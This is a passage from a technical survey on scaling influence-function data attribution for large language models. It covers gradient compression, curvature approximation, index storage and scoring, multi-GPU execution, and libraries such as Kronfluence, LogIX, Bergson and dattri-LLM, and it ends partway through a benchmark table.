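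The proof uses the new coordinates, in which the allowed queries are exactly the vectors of length 1 or less and the error is $\tilde q^{\top}(I-R)t_i$, where $R$ is a matrix of rank at most $k$. The error is largest when the query points in the same direction as the leftover vector $(I-R)t_i$, so the largest squared error is the squared length of that vector. The remaining task is to reconstruct the vectors $t_i$ from $k$ numbers each with the smallest average squared error, which PCA is known to do.

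The remaining error is the sum of the eigenvalues that PCA discards. Suppose the half-whitened gradients have four principal components, with eigenvalues (average squared sizes) of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Keeping the top two leaves an error of 2, the lowest possible for any linear method that stores two numbers per gradient. Keeping two random directions would leave an error of 5 on average.

The criterion is pessimistic because it takes the maximum over queries separately for each training example before averaging, and no single real query is likely to be the worst for all of them. The theorem also covers only linear methods with a fixed number of coordinates, so it does not establish how many bits to use for each coordinate or whether a nonlinear method, such as rank-1 factors, could do better.

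### From principal components to sign bits

PCA on complete gradients with billions of entries is impractical, so EOGP approximates it separately for each linear layer, or module. It first uses EK-FAC to narrow the gradient down to a manageable set of candidate directions. EK-FAC supplies a curvature $\lambda_j$ for each of its directions, which is also a rough estimate of the average squared gradient there. Half-whitening then gives an average squared size of about

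$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

the same fraction as in Choe and colleagues' case for high-curvature directions. EOGP therefore keeps the directions with the highest curvature, 262,144 per module in the tests on large models. Two small matrix multiplications per module compute the components, so a program never has to form a huge projection matrix.

These directions are only approximately right. EK-FAC derives them from a layer's inputs and output gradients separately. It also fits its curvatures to text sampled from the model, whereas training gradients come from real text. EOGP corrects for this by running PCA on the candidate components of a sample of training gradients. Suppose four examples have components (2, 2), (−1, −1), (3, 3) and (1, 1) along two EK-FAC directions. Keeping only one of these directions loses half of every gradient's squared length, but PCA finds the diagonal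 direction (1, 1), which preserves all of it.

Heo and colleagues prove that, on the gradients used to fit the PCA, this correction never gives a larger average reconstruction error than keeping the top $k$ EK-FAC directions. For the large models, they fitted the PCA on 10,000 conversations and kept between 256 and 8,192 components per module. PCA on 10,000 gradients yields at most 10,000 components, so a $k$ above that would need a larger sample. For larger outputs, a variant called EOGP-R replaces PCA with a fast random transform.

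The last step reduces each component to its sign and stores one shared scale per module, equal to the average absolute value of the components. For example, the components (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −1.0) have signs (+, −, +, −) and a scale of 0.5, so the stored version represents (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The query keeps full precision. If its components are (1, 0, 2, −1), the exact contribution to the score is 0.5 + 0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.1, and the one-bit version gives 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 2 + 1) = 2.0.

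With 2,048 components per module, each module's signs take 256 bytes and its scale takes 2. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 448 modules, so the compressed gradient of one training example takes 448 × 258 = 115,584 bytes, or about 115.6 KB. The uncompressed gradient takes 62.4 GB, roughly 540,000 times as much. A compressed index of 100 million examples would take about 11.6 TB.

These figures exclude the PCA correction matrices, which take a fixed amount of storage regardless of the number of examples. Each module needs its own matrix with 262,144 × 2,048 entries, which takes about 1.07 GB in half precision. All 448 matrices together take 481 GB, more than the stored examples until the index has over 4 million of them. For 100 million examples, the matrices add only about 4 per cent. Keeping 256 components per module instead of 2,048 would shrink them to about 60 GB in total, and EOGP-R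 doesn't need them.

### How well EOGP preserves the scores

Heo and colleagues first compared EOGP with retraining, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. For each method, they stored between 12 and 1,536 KB per example, whereas an uncompressed gradient takes 162 MB. EOGP at 96 KB had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS or LoRIF at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC that does not estimate the curvature along each direction separately.

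They also removed the 50 to 300 training sequences that each method ranked as most influential on a set of validation texts, then retrained with five random seeds. Removing the sequences from a better ranking should raise perplexity on those texts more, and removing EOGP's top-ranked sequences raised it more than removing those of the other compressed methods.

The comparison with LoRIF is less reliable than the others. Heo and colleagues used their own version, which kept 256 curvature directions per layer, while Li and colleagues kept between 2,048 and 16,384 in their main GPT-2 experiments. However, those experiments used a much larger training set, and Li and colleagues also kept 256 for a small training set.

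Heo and colleagues tested the methods on the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, which have 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They ranked 1,000 candidate examples for each of 100 queries and compared the results with those of uncompressed EK-FAC. At equal storage per example, EOGP generally agreed with EK-FAC more closely than the other methods did, both over the whole ranking and in the top 20. With less than 16 KB per example, it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. EOGP uses EK-FAC's curvature, which might favour it in this test, but it also beat versions of LoGra and GraSS that used the same curvature.

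The task was easier than a real search because it had few candidates. The top 20 of 1,000 examples are the top 2 per cent, whereas someone searching 10 million documents may read only the top 20, or 0.0002 per cent. Small errors in the scores are more likely to change which documents reach the top 20 when there are that many candidates.

On OLMo 2 7B, EOGP agreed with EK-FAC about equally well in the top 20 whether it stored each component in one bit or 16, as long as the number of components was the same. When both versions used the same amount of storage, the one-bit version did better because it could keep about 16 times as many components.

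One-bit storage distorts the scores of other methods much more. On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues kept each method's projection dimension fixed and measured the Pearson correlation between its scores with 16-bit storage and its scores with one-bit storage. The table gives the median correlation over queries for three sizes of one-bit index.

| Method | 12 KB per example | 24 KB per example | 96 KB per example |
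|---|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LoGra with PCA | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| LoGra with random matrices | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GraSS | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

Heo and colleagues suggest that half-whitening improves one-bit storage by evening out the sizes of the components. One-bit storage keeps each component's sign but replaces its size with a shared average. This changes (1, 1.2, −0.9, −1.1) only slightly, to (1.05, 1.05, −1.05, −1.05). But for (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) the average is about 2.6, so the large component shrinks to a quarter of its size and the small ones grow 26-fold. LoGra and GraSS store gradients without half-whitening, and their small components tend to lie in flat directions, which the inverse curvature matrix then magnifies. This would also explain why the one-bit scores of LoGra and GraSS get worse as components are added.

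### Sketches and low-bit storage for fine-tuning gradients

Fine-tuning with LoRA changes only small add-on matrices, so the gradients are much shorter and simpler compression may be enough. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score a chatbot's responses. Each gradient had 42 million entries and took up 160 MB. They compressed each one to 65,536 numbers, or 256 KB, which reduces the storage for 100,000 gradients from 15.6 TB to 24.4 GB.

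Their method, OPORP (Li and Li, 2023), is closely related to the sparse projection in GraSS. It shuffles the entries of the gradient, gives each a random sign, divides them into bins of equal size and adds up each bin. If the shuffled gradient is (2, −1, 4, 0, 3, 1), the signs are (+, −, +, +, −, −) and there are two bins, the sums are 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 and 0 − 3 − 1 = −4. Every gradient must get the same shuffle and signs.

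Ordinary sparse projection assigns entries to bins independently, so some bins receive more than others. Li and Li show that giving every bin the same number of entries multiplies the variance of the estimates by $(D-k)/(D-1)$, where $D$ is the original length and $k$ is the number of bins. This halves the variance when $k$ is half of $D$. With 42 million entries and 65,536 bins, the factor is about 0.998, so equalizing the bins barely improves accuracy.

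Min and colleagues used compressed gradients to find preference labels that they had deliberately flipped to favour longer or more flattering responses. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a flipped example gets a higher score than an unflipped one. Compressed gradients scored 0.800 for length and 0.711 for flattery, while uncompressed gradients scored 0.794 and 0.715. Using compressed gradients was also 2.5 times as fast. Compression therefore preserved enough information to find these labels, but the test used only LoRA gradients, and a full gradient of the same model would be about 190 times as long.

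Min and colleagues borrowed their shuffling technique from *Token-wise Influential Training Data Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2024). That paper compressed gradients more than 200,000-fold so that a program could search them from disk or memory within minutes.

Low-bit storage also works for choosing fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LESS, which randomly projects LoRA gradients and selects the training examples whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as those of a target task. LESS does not use a curvature matrix. Storing one bit per number instead of 16 reduced the stored gradients from 16.54 GB to 1.03 GB, and the selected data remained about as useful for fine-tuning.

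More bits do not always preserve more information, because the result also depends on the rounding rule. Ananta and colleagues divide each gradient by its largest absolute value before rounding. With two bits, the available levels are −1, 0 and 1, so every number less than half the size of the largest becomes zero. The gradient (1.0, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), while one-bit storage would keep all four signs.

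## Holding curvature and scoring a stored index

Computing influence scores from stored gradients also requires the inverse curvature matrix, and leaving it out makes the scores much worse. In the GPT-2 test by Li and colleagues, plain dot products of projected gradients had an LDS of 0.058, compared with 0.312 for LoGra, which combines gradients of the same size with a curvature matrix. The matrix does not grow with the number of training examples, but it can easily be too large for a GPU's memory.

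### EK-FAC's memory in the full parameter space

For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, EK-FAC keeps an $M\times M$ matrix of principal directions for the inputs, a $P\times P$ matrix of principal directions for the output gradients, and one curvature for each of the $MP$ weights. Relative to the layer's own parameters, this comes to

$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1.$$

EK-FAC statistics for a square layer take three numbers per parameter. In a transformer's feed-forward layers, one side is often four times as wide as the other, which raises the total to 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25. A matrix with 32,768 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 268 million weights, and its EK-FAC statistics contain 1.4 billion numbers. In half precision, 128 such matrices need about 360 GB for the statistics and 69 GB for the weights. Ruis and colleagues estimate nine or ten numbers per parameter for real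 models.

The EK-FAC run on the 52-billion-parameter model saved memory with the block shortcut that Ruis and colleagues later tested on GPT-2. It kept only two diagonal blocks of each layer's summary matrices, which ignores correlations between the two halves of the layer's inputs. The matrices of principal directions then take half the space, so the total falls from 5.25 to 4.25/2 + 1 = 3.125. Finding the directions also takes about a quarter of the arithmetic, because the work grows with the cube of the width. In a test on an 810-million-parameter model, using blocks changed the scores only slightly.

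Another option is to keep the statistics in CPU memory. LogIX, the software that Choe and colleagues released with LoGra, can do this and copy each layer's share to the GPU only while the forward or backward pass is at that layer. This can slow the pass if the connection between the CPU and GPU is slow.

### The curvature matrix after projection

If projection leaves $D$ numbers for a layer, the layer's curvature matrix has $D^2$ entries. This is manageable when $D$ is small. With 64 × 64 numbers per layer, $D$ is 4,096 and the matrix takes 67 MB at four bytes per entry. A single matrix for TrackStar's 65,536 numbers per passage would take 17 GB, but Chang and colleagues divide the numbers into 16 groups of 4,096, each covering either the attention or the feed-forward weights of several neighbouring layers. They keep one matrix per group, about 1 GB in total, and ignore interactions between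 groups.

Larger projections are more accurate, but the curvature matrix grows with the square of the projected size $D$. Halving the width divisor in the tests by Li and colleagues makes $D$ four times as large and the matrix 16 times as large. With a divisor of 4, a 768 × 3,072 layer of GPT-2 projects to 192 × 768 = 147,456 numbers. Its curvature matrix has 21.7 billion entries and takes 87 GB, which doesn't fit on an 80 GB GPU, and inverting the matrix takes additional memory.

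LoGra's matrices for all the layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, would take about 2.7 TB. EK-FAC's statistics for the same model took 2.1 GiB and cover the full parameter space. LoGra's matrices are larger because they record how every projected number varies with every other, so replacing them with EK-FAC's factors might lose some accuracy.

### Truncating the curvature

LoRIF keeps only the directions in which the stored gradients are largest. For one layer, let $X$ be the matrix whose $N$ rows are the stored gradients. The curvature matrix is

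$$C=X^{\top}X+\lambda I.$$

A truncated SVD approximates $X$ by its $r$ largest terms, $\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. Each $v_i$ is a direction of length 1 in the projected space, at right angles to the others, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum of the gradients' squared components along it. The vectors $u_i$ cancel out of $X^{\top}X$, which leaves

$$C\approx\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2\,v_iv_i^{\top}+\lambda I.$$

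The Woodbury identity gives the inverse of a matrix of this kind, a low-rank part plus a simple part, without ever forming it. If $V_r$ has the directions $v_i$ as its columns and $\Sigma_r$ has the values $\sigma_i$ on its diagonal, then

$$C^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I-\frac{1}{\lambda^2}V_r\left(\Sigma_r^{-2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}V_r^{\top}.$$

The matrix in brackets is diagonal, so inverting it takes only $r$ divisions. Multiplying everything out gives a simpler form:

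$$C^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I-\sum_{i=1}^{r}w_i\,v_iv_i^{\top},\qquad w_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda(\lambda+\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The inverse is exact along each direction that LoRIF keeps, where it equals $1/\lambda-w_i=1/(\lambda+\sigma_i^2)$. Along any other direction it equals $1/\lambda$, as if the curvature there were zero.

A small example confirms the identity. Suppose the index contains one gradient, (1, 2), and the damping is 5. The curvature matrix and its ordinary inverse are

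$$C=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\2&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\frac{1}{50}\begin{pmatrix}9&-2\\-2&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&-0.04\\-0.04&0.12\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the Woodbury route, the only direction is $v=(1,2)/\sqrt5$, with $\sigma^2=5$ and $w=5/(5\times10)=0.1$. This gives

$$0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-0.1\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.18&-0.04\\-0.04&0.12\end{pmatrix}.$$

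If we add a second gradient, (1, −0.5), at right angles to the first, and the truncation drops it, the truncated inverse along it is still 0.2. The gradient's squared length is 1.25, so the true inverse is 1/6.25 = 0.16, and the truncated inverse is 25 per cent too high. If the squared length were 0.05, the error would be 1 per cent. Truncation is therefore safe when the curvature it drops is small compared with the damping.

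LoRIF stores only $V_r$ and the $r$ values of $\sigma_i$, which reduces memory from $D^2$ numbers to about $Dr$. The table shows the memory needed for the 768 × 3,072 layer, using values of $r$ from the GPT-2 experiments and four bytes per number.

| Width divisor | $D$ | Full matrix | $r$ | Truncated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,304 | 21 MB | 1,024 | 9 MB |
| 16 | 9,216 | 340 MB | 2,048 | 75 MB |
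| 8 | 36,864 | 5.4 GB | 4,096 | 0.6 GB |
| 4 | 147,456 | 87 GB | 4,096 | 2.4 GB |

### How many directions to keep

When $r$ is zero, the score is a plain dot product. As $r$ grows, the LDS rises and gets close to the full-matrix value long before $r$ reaches $D$. With a width divisor of 16 and uncompressed projected gradients, Li and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.208 at $r$ = 2,048 and 0.214 with the full matrix, a difference within the margin of error.

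With a divisor of 4, the full matrix ran out of memory, so there is no full-matrix result to compare against. Truncated curvature gave an LDS of 0.353 at $r$ = 4,096 and 0.388 at $r$ = 16,384, close to the 0.394 of EK-FAC without gradient compression. Truncated curvature can therefore be very accurate, but this result needed a 2.2 TiB index and 26 minutes to score the queries. With only one term stored per gradient, the LDS levels off at a smaller $r$.

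It is surprising that so few directions are enough, because the gradients are not very concentrated. In a sample of 100,000 training examples per model, the top 10 per cent of directions accounted for 42 to 49 per cent of the gradients' squared size on GPT-2, 36 to 43 per cent on OLMo-3-7B and 53 to 77 per cent on Apertus-70B. Li and colleagues explain the result with the score formula. For a query gradient $q$ and a training gradient $g$, the truncated score is

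$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,q\cdot g-\sum_{i=1}^{r}w_i\,(v_i\cdot q)(v_i\cdot g).$$

The first term covers every direction, so truncation loses only the corrections for the directions it drops. These corrections are small for two reasons. Where $\sigma_i^2$ is far below $\lambda$, the weight $w_i$ is about $\sigma_i^2/\lambda^2$, so dividing $\sigma_i$ by ten divides the weight by about a hundred. The training gradients' typical component in that direction also becomes ten times smaller.

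The choice of damping also helps. Li and colleagues set LoRIF's damping to a tenth of the average curvature over the top $r$ directions. This is higher than LoGra's usual damping, which is a tenth of the average over all directions. Their released code uses a different rule that they found more stable when $r$ changes, and it has an optional correction that gives the dropped directions an average curvature instead of zero.

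LoRIF computes the SVD once, after storing all the gradients. It rebuilds the gradients from their factors in batches, so $X$ never has to fit in memory. On GPT-2 with a divisor of 4, the SVD took 30 minutes with one term per gradient and $r$ = 4,096, and five hours with 32 terms and $r$ = 16,384. On Apertus-70B, the SVD took up to five hours, compared with 195 hours to compute and store the gradients.

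The index sizes that Li and colleagues report leave out $V_r$ because it does not grow with the number of examples. For GPT-2 with a divisor of 4 and $r$ = 4,096, $V_r$ would take about 87 GB over all layers, nearly five times the 16.6 GiB of stored gradients. For OLMo-3-7B, where $r$ was 256, it would take about 26 GB, compared with an index of 647 GiB. The truncated curvature therefore adds little to the storage needed for a large dataset, but it can take more space than the gradients when the index is small.

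### What happens when a query arrives

Scoring a stored index follows nearly the same steps as a recompute design, except that the second loop reads gradients instead of computing them:

```
for each query q:
    p = project(gradient of q)
    v[q] = inverse curvature times p

for each batch of stored gradients:
    load the batch from disk
    for each query q:
        scores = dot products of v[q] with the batch
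        update q's list of highest scores
```

The second loop does not use the model, so the program can remove the model from GPU memory. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Choe and colleagues needed 14 GB of GPU memory to score four queries with LoGra and 75 GB with EK-FAC, which has to keep running the model.

Keeping only the highest scores also saves space. Chang and colleagues ran 5,415 factual queries against 365 million passages, which produces about 2 trillion scores and would take 8 TB at four bytes each. Keeping the top 1,000 passages for each query leaves only 5.4 million entries. However, the discarded scores are needed to correlate two queries' scores across all the documents, as Ruis and colleagues did.

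In its version of the second loop, LoRIF computes the plain dot product from the stored factors, then rebuilds each gradient on the GPU and multiplies it by $V_r^{\top}$ to get the correction. This adds about $rD$ multiplications per layer for each stored gradient, however many queries there are.

### Preconditioning one side or both

LoGra multiplies only the query gradient by the inverse curvature matrix. TrackStar multiplies both the query and training gradients by the square root of that inverse, which is the half-whitening step in EOGP. The scores are the same because the two square roots multiply to give the full inverse.

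Take a query gradient (2, 3), a training gradient (4, 6), and curvatures of 4 and 9 along the two axes. Preconditioning the query alone gives (1/2, 1/3), and its dot product with (4, 6) is 2 + 2 = 4. Half-preconditioning both gradients means dividing their components by 2 and 3, the square roots of the curvatures. The results are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and their dot product is also 4.

If the index stores gradients without preconditioning, an engineer can change the damping or the curvature estimate and rescore immediately. With half-preconditioned gradients, the same change requires rewriting every stored vector, and TrackStar's index for C4 takes up 87 TB. But half-preconditioning treats queries and training examples alike, so a program can use standard vector-search software or divide each vector by its length to compare directions. After that division, the two approaches no longer give the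 same scores unless both divide by the half-preconditioned lengths.

Preconditioning the queries takes very little of the total time. On OLMo-3-7B, Li and colleagues measured 782.1 seconds for LoGra and 781.4 seconds for dot products without curvature, over an index of the same size.

### Reading while computing

In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 queries and 232,585 training examples, LoGra took 211 seconds to compute the scores, and 96 per cent of that time went to loading gradients from disk. Storing one term per gradient cut the loading time about fortyfold and the total to 11 seconds. Truncating the curvature as well cut the total to 7 seconds, 30 times as fast as LoGra. The 11-second figure is uncertain, because another test in the same paper gives 72.7 seconds for what appears to be the same configuration with only 487 queries. With either figure, most of the improvement comes from reading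 less data.

A program can save time by loading the next batch while the GPU scores the current one. If loading a batch takes 0.8 seconds and scoring it takes 0.1 seconds per 100 queries, then 400 queries take 1.2 seconds per batch when the two steps run in turn and 0.8 seconds when they overlap. With overlap, the time stays at 0.8 seconds up to 800 queries. Beyond that, scoring takes longer than loading, and 1,600 queries take 1.6 seconds per batch.

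Choe and colleagues observed nearly this pattern with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, loading 256 stored gradients at a time. With four queries, LoGra scored about 1,600 query-example pairs per second, or one batch every 0.64 seconds. With 256 queries, it scored about 79,000 pairs per second, or one batch every 0.83 seconds. Each batch therefore took only 30 per cent longer with 64 times as many queries. EK-FAC, which recomputed the gradients for every four queries, scored 12.2 pairs per second.

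LogIX speeds up reading the index in two ways. It uses memory-mapped files, which avoid an extra copy between the operating system's memory and the program's. It also reads the index from beginning to end, which is faster than reading it in random order and works because each query needs every stored gradient.

The more compressed the index is, the fewer queries can share a scan with little added time. In the GPT-2 test, LoGra spent about 203 seconds loading and 8 seconds on arithmetic for 1,000 queries. If the arithmetic grew in proportion to the number of queries, it would take as long as loading at around 24,000 queries. With one term per gradient, loading takes only about 5 seconds, so the arithmetic already takes at least as long at 1,000 queries. LoRIF's most compressed version with a divisor of 4 took 25.5 seconds to score 487 queries, although reading its 16.6 GiB at LoGra's speed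 would take only about 6 seconds. Most of the remaining time probably goes to multiplying by $V_r$, which a faster disk would not speed up.

Someone with a single follow-up question benefits least, because one query on a disk-bound index takes almost as long as a thousand. At 3 GB per second, roughly the speed in the GPT-2 test, a single drive would need eight hours to read TrackStar's 87 TB.

### Exact or approximate search

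Approximate nearest-neighbour search could avoid reading the whole index. A common version clusters the stored vectors in advance and compares each query only with vectors in the most promising clusters. Text search engines use this technique on collections of billions of embeddings. LoGra, TrackStar, LoRIF and EOGP all score every stored example instead. Choe and colleagues considered building LogIX on a GPU vector database, which they expect would read data more efficiently in production, but they chose plain files to make it easier to try out different algorithms.

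Gradients are also harder to cluster than text embeddings. They have many more dimensions, and the inverse curvature matrix boosts the weaker directions, so a great many directions contribute similar amounts to the score. Vectors spread over that many directions tend to be almost equally far apart, so they form few clear clusters. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions contain useful information. Scores for their models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers per passage, while scores for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving.

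Approximate search would probably save the most time when there is only one query. A thousand unrelated queries may together need most of the clusters, so the program would read nearly the whole index anyway. Approximate search, like a word-overlap filter, would also miss some influential examples with no sign in the results that they were missed.

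## Spreading the work over many devices

Computing training gradients is easy to spread over many devices, because each example's gradient doesn't depend on the other examples. Curvature is harder to divide, because its statistics combine many examples. Models too large for one GPU's memory are also harder to handle, because the standard ways of splitting them add the examples' gradients together, and influence functions need each gradient separately.

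### Stages that divide and stages that wait

Suppose eight GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, index 10 million sequences. Each GPU computes and projects the gradients for 1.25 million sequences and writes its own piece of the index, called a shard. The GPUs don't need to exchange anything, so Quirke and colleagues compare their timings with an ideal in which the running time is a fixed start-up time plus the total work divided by the number of GPUs. If start-up takes 5 minutes and the work takes 160 minutes on one GPU, 16 GPUs finish in 15 minutes, 11 times as fast as one GPU.

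The job ends only when the slowest GPU finishes, so each should get about the same amount of text. Padding also wastes time. Batching a 100-token document with a 500-token one means adding 400 empty tokens to the short document, which makes 40 per cent of the batch useless. Bergson groups documents of similar length and varies how many go into each batch, so that every batch has roughly the same number of tokens.

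Curvature statistics need one exchange between GPUs. EK-FAC's summary matrices are averages over tokens, so each GPU can add up the contributions of its own tokens, and the GPUs can then add their totals. If one GPU has processed a token with layer input (1, 2) and another has processed one with (3, 1), the combined total is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&5\\5&5\end{pmatrix},$$

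and dividing by two gives the average that a single GPU would have found. The GPUs must share totals and token counts rather than averages, or a GPU with little text would count as much as one with a lot. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the total for the inputs takes 67 MB at four bytes per entry, however much text the GPU has processed. LogIX synchronises its statistics in a final step, after the last batch.

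EK-FAC then eigendecomposes each summary matrix to find the principal directions. These calculations are independent, so different GPUs can process different layers. KFAC-JAX, a library that uses the same kind of curvature to train networks, has a `distributed_inverses` setting that is on by default in its *Standard API*.

The pieces are very unequal, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, some summary matrices have 3,584 rows and others have 18,944. The work grows with the cube of the width, so each of the larger matrices takes about 150 times as much arithmetic as one of the smaller ones. The model has 84 of the larger matrices, three in each of its 28 blocks. Four GPUs would take 21 each, but beyond 84 GPUs there would be almost no work left to assign unless the program also split individual decompositions.

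Once the directions are ready, EK-FAC goes through a sample of the data again to estimate the curvature along each one. A GPU cannot start on a layer until it has that layer's directions. After that, the work consists of sums over examples, which can be split across GPUs as easily as before.

Searching a divided index takes little communication. The program sends the preconditioned query gradient to every shard, each shard returns its top results, and the program merges the lists. Suppose someone wants the top two examples, and the best scores are 9, 4 and 3 in one shard and 8, 7 and 1 in another. The first shard returns 9 and 4, the second returns 8 and 7, and the top two after merging are 9 and 8. The merged list is exact because an example among the best two overall must also be among the best two in its shard. With 100 shards and the top 1,000 from each, the program merges only 100,000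 scores, however many examples the shards contain.

Splitting the index also multiplies the reading speed. Spread over 100 drives, TrackStar's index would take about five minutes to read instead of eight hours.

Alternatively, Bergson can run an approximate search that reads fewer gradients by passing them to FAISS, a vector search library. Bergson's documentation describes a setting that sorts the gradients into 1,024 clusters. By default, a query searches only 10 clusters, or about 1 per cent of the gradients if the clusters are equally full. Building the FAISS index in several shards also reduces peak memory.

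### Models too large for one GPU

In data-parallel execution, every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. In training, the GPUs average their gradients after each backward pass to keep the copies identical. PyTorch's version is called distributed data parallel (DDP). It only works if the model fits on one GPU. A 72-billion-parameter model takes about 145 GB in half precision, slightly more than the 141 GB on an H200.

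Fully sharded data parallel (FSDP) execution gives each GPU only a slice of every layer's weights. When the computation reaches a layer, the GPUs send one another their slices. Each GPU then briefly holds the whole layer, runs its own examples through it, and discards the other GPUs' slices. During the backward pass, the GPUs add up their gradients for the layer, and each keeps the part that matches its slice. With four GPUs, a 110-billion-parameter model takes up about 55 GB on each. The GPUs have to exchange the weights for every batch, so small batches are inefficient.

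Both methods discard the separate gradients used to compute influence scores. Suppose example A has the gradient (2, −1, 0, 3) and B has (−2, 1, 4, 1). FSDP adds them to get (0, 0, 4, 4), then leaves (0, 0) on one GPU and (4, 4) on the other, so A's gradient can't be recovered from these pieces.

The problem comes from adding different examples' gradients together, not from slicing them. A dot product is a sum over parameters, so each GPU can compute its part separately. If the preconditioned query gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the program had kept A's gradient separate, the first GPU could compute 2 − 1 = 1 from its slice, the second could compute 0 + 3 = 3, and the sum would be the correct score of 4.

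FSDP slices the weights across GPUs, but each layer's inputs and output gradients stay whole on the GPU that processed the example, so hooks can capture them there. The remaining difficulty is detecting when a step has ended. Liu and colleagues found that under DDP, PyTorch's hooks on individual parameters run before the GPUs combine their gradients, and that under FSDP they don't run at all. dattri-LLM therefore uses a PyTorch callback that runs at the end of the whole backward pass.

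For large jobs, a program can combine the two forms of parallelism by dividing the GPUs into groups, splitting one copy of the model across each group, and giving each group its own part of the data. Quirke and colleagues used this arrangement to collect gradients from a 12-billion-parameter model on 16 A100 GPUs, with one copy of the model on each of two eight-GPU machines. Adding more groups is straightforward because they don't need to communicate while computing gradients for attribution, whereas in training they would have to combine their gradients at every step.

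### Four public libraries

Four public libraries handle most of this work. They differ mainly in what they save to disk, which determines how much computation a later query can reuse.

Kronfluence is an EK-FAC library that recomputes training gradients for later queries. The user first fits and saves the curvature factors, which later queries can reuse, then computes and saves a table of scores for a chosen set of queries. Kronfluence can shrink the query gradients with a low-rank SVD, and it supports DDP and FSDP. The project's July 2024 README, *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, suggests trying LogIX for models larger than Llama 3 8B or for large numbers of queries.

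LogIX logs gradients during a backward pass, much as training software logs the loss. The user wraps each batch in a short block of code, and hooks capture the projected gradients and write them to memory-mapped files with an identifier for each example. Later queries read these files through an ordinary data loader.

Sources disagree about whether LogIX can split a model. LogIX and the Kronfluence README both list FSDP as supported, but Liu and colleagues list only DDP for LogIX and ran it with DDP in their benchmark. This matters a great deal for models above about 70 billion parameters.

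According to Bergson's *Command Line Interface*, `build` creates a reusable store of compressed gradients and `query` searches it, while `score` recomputes gradients in a pass through the data for a fixed set of queries and can leave them uncompressed. The store is a memory-mapped file that keeps each layer's gradients separate, so a user can search only some of the layers. By default, Bergson projects each layer's gradient to 16 × 16 = 256 numbers. This is probably too few for users who care about accuracy, because larger projections improved the LDS substantially in tests by Hu and colleagues.

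Bergson can split both the model and the EK-FAC curvature statistics across GPUs. It also saves the output of every stage by default, so the user need not repeat the curvature fit if scoring crashes.

dattri-LLM has the most elaborate storage. It labels each gradient with a hash, a short code computed from the example's own tokens, so shuffling the data doesn't affect the label and a program can fetch one example's gradient without scanning the store. Each GPU writes to its own folder, and the library merges the folders' indexes when it reads them. A user can therefore collect gradients on eight GPUs and analyse them on one.

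The library writes each record before adding it to the index and replaces the index in a single operation, so everything indexed before a crash remains readable. Different attribution methods can use the same stored gradients without loading the model, as long as the gradients have the form and come from the checkpoints that each method needs.

| Library | What it saves | What a later query can reuse | Ways of dividing the model and data |
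|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | Curvature factors and scores | Curvature factors | DDP, FSDP |
| LogIX | Projected gradients and statistics | Gradients and statistics | DDP; sources disagree on FSDP |
| Bergson | Gradients, or only scores; curvature statistics | Gradients and curvature statistics | DDP, FSDP, or both together |
| dattri-LLM | Full or projected gradients | Gradients | DDP, FSDP |

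Bergson, LogIX and dattri-LLM can all attach to existing training software, but only dattri-LLM does so without modifying the trainer. Quirke and colleagues estimate that collecting raw gradients with Bergson during training adds 17 per cent to the running time. This is far less than a separate pass would add, but the parameters change throughout training, so the collected gradients don't form an index for the finished model.

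This software doesn't fully support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Recent implementations of these models store all the experts' weights in one large block. According to Bergson's *Limitations*, the library doesn't attribute anything to experts stored this way, so a run on such a model would leave out many of its parameters. Quirke and colleagues report the same problem in Kronfluence.

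### A benchmark up to 110 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues compared their library with the other three on eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Each run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens on four H200 GPUs, using one query for models up to 32 billion parameters and four for the two larger models. For each combination of library, method and model, they used the largest batch size that worked. The timings include estimating the curvature but not loading the model.

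The comparison used 64 × 64 projections in every library that supported them. Kronfluence has no such option, so it used full gradients. The table gives sequences per second for plain dot products and for EK-FAC.

| Method and library | 0.5B | 3B | 14B | 110B | Largest model completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products, dattri-LLM | 613 | 186 | 49.9 | 6.9 | 110B |
| Dot products, Bergson | 68.8 | 43.2 | 24.6 | 4.9 | 110B |
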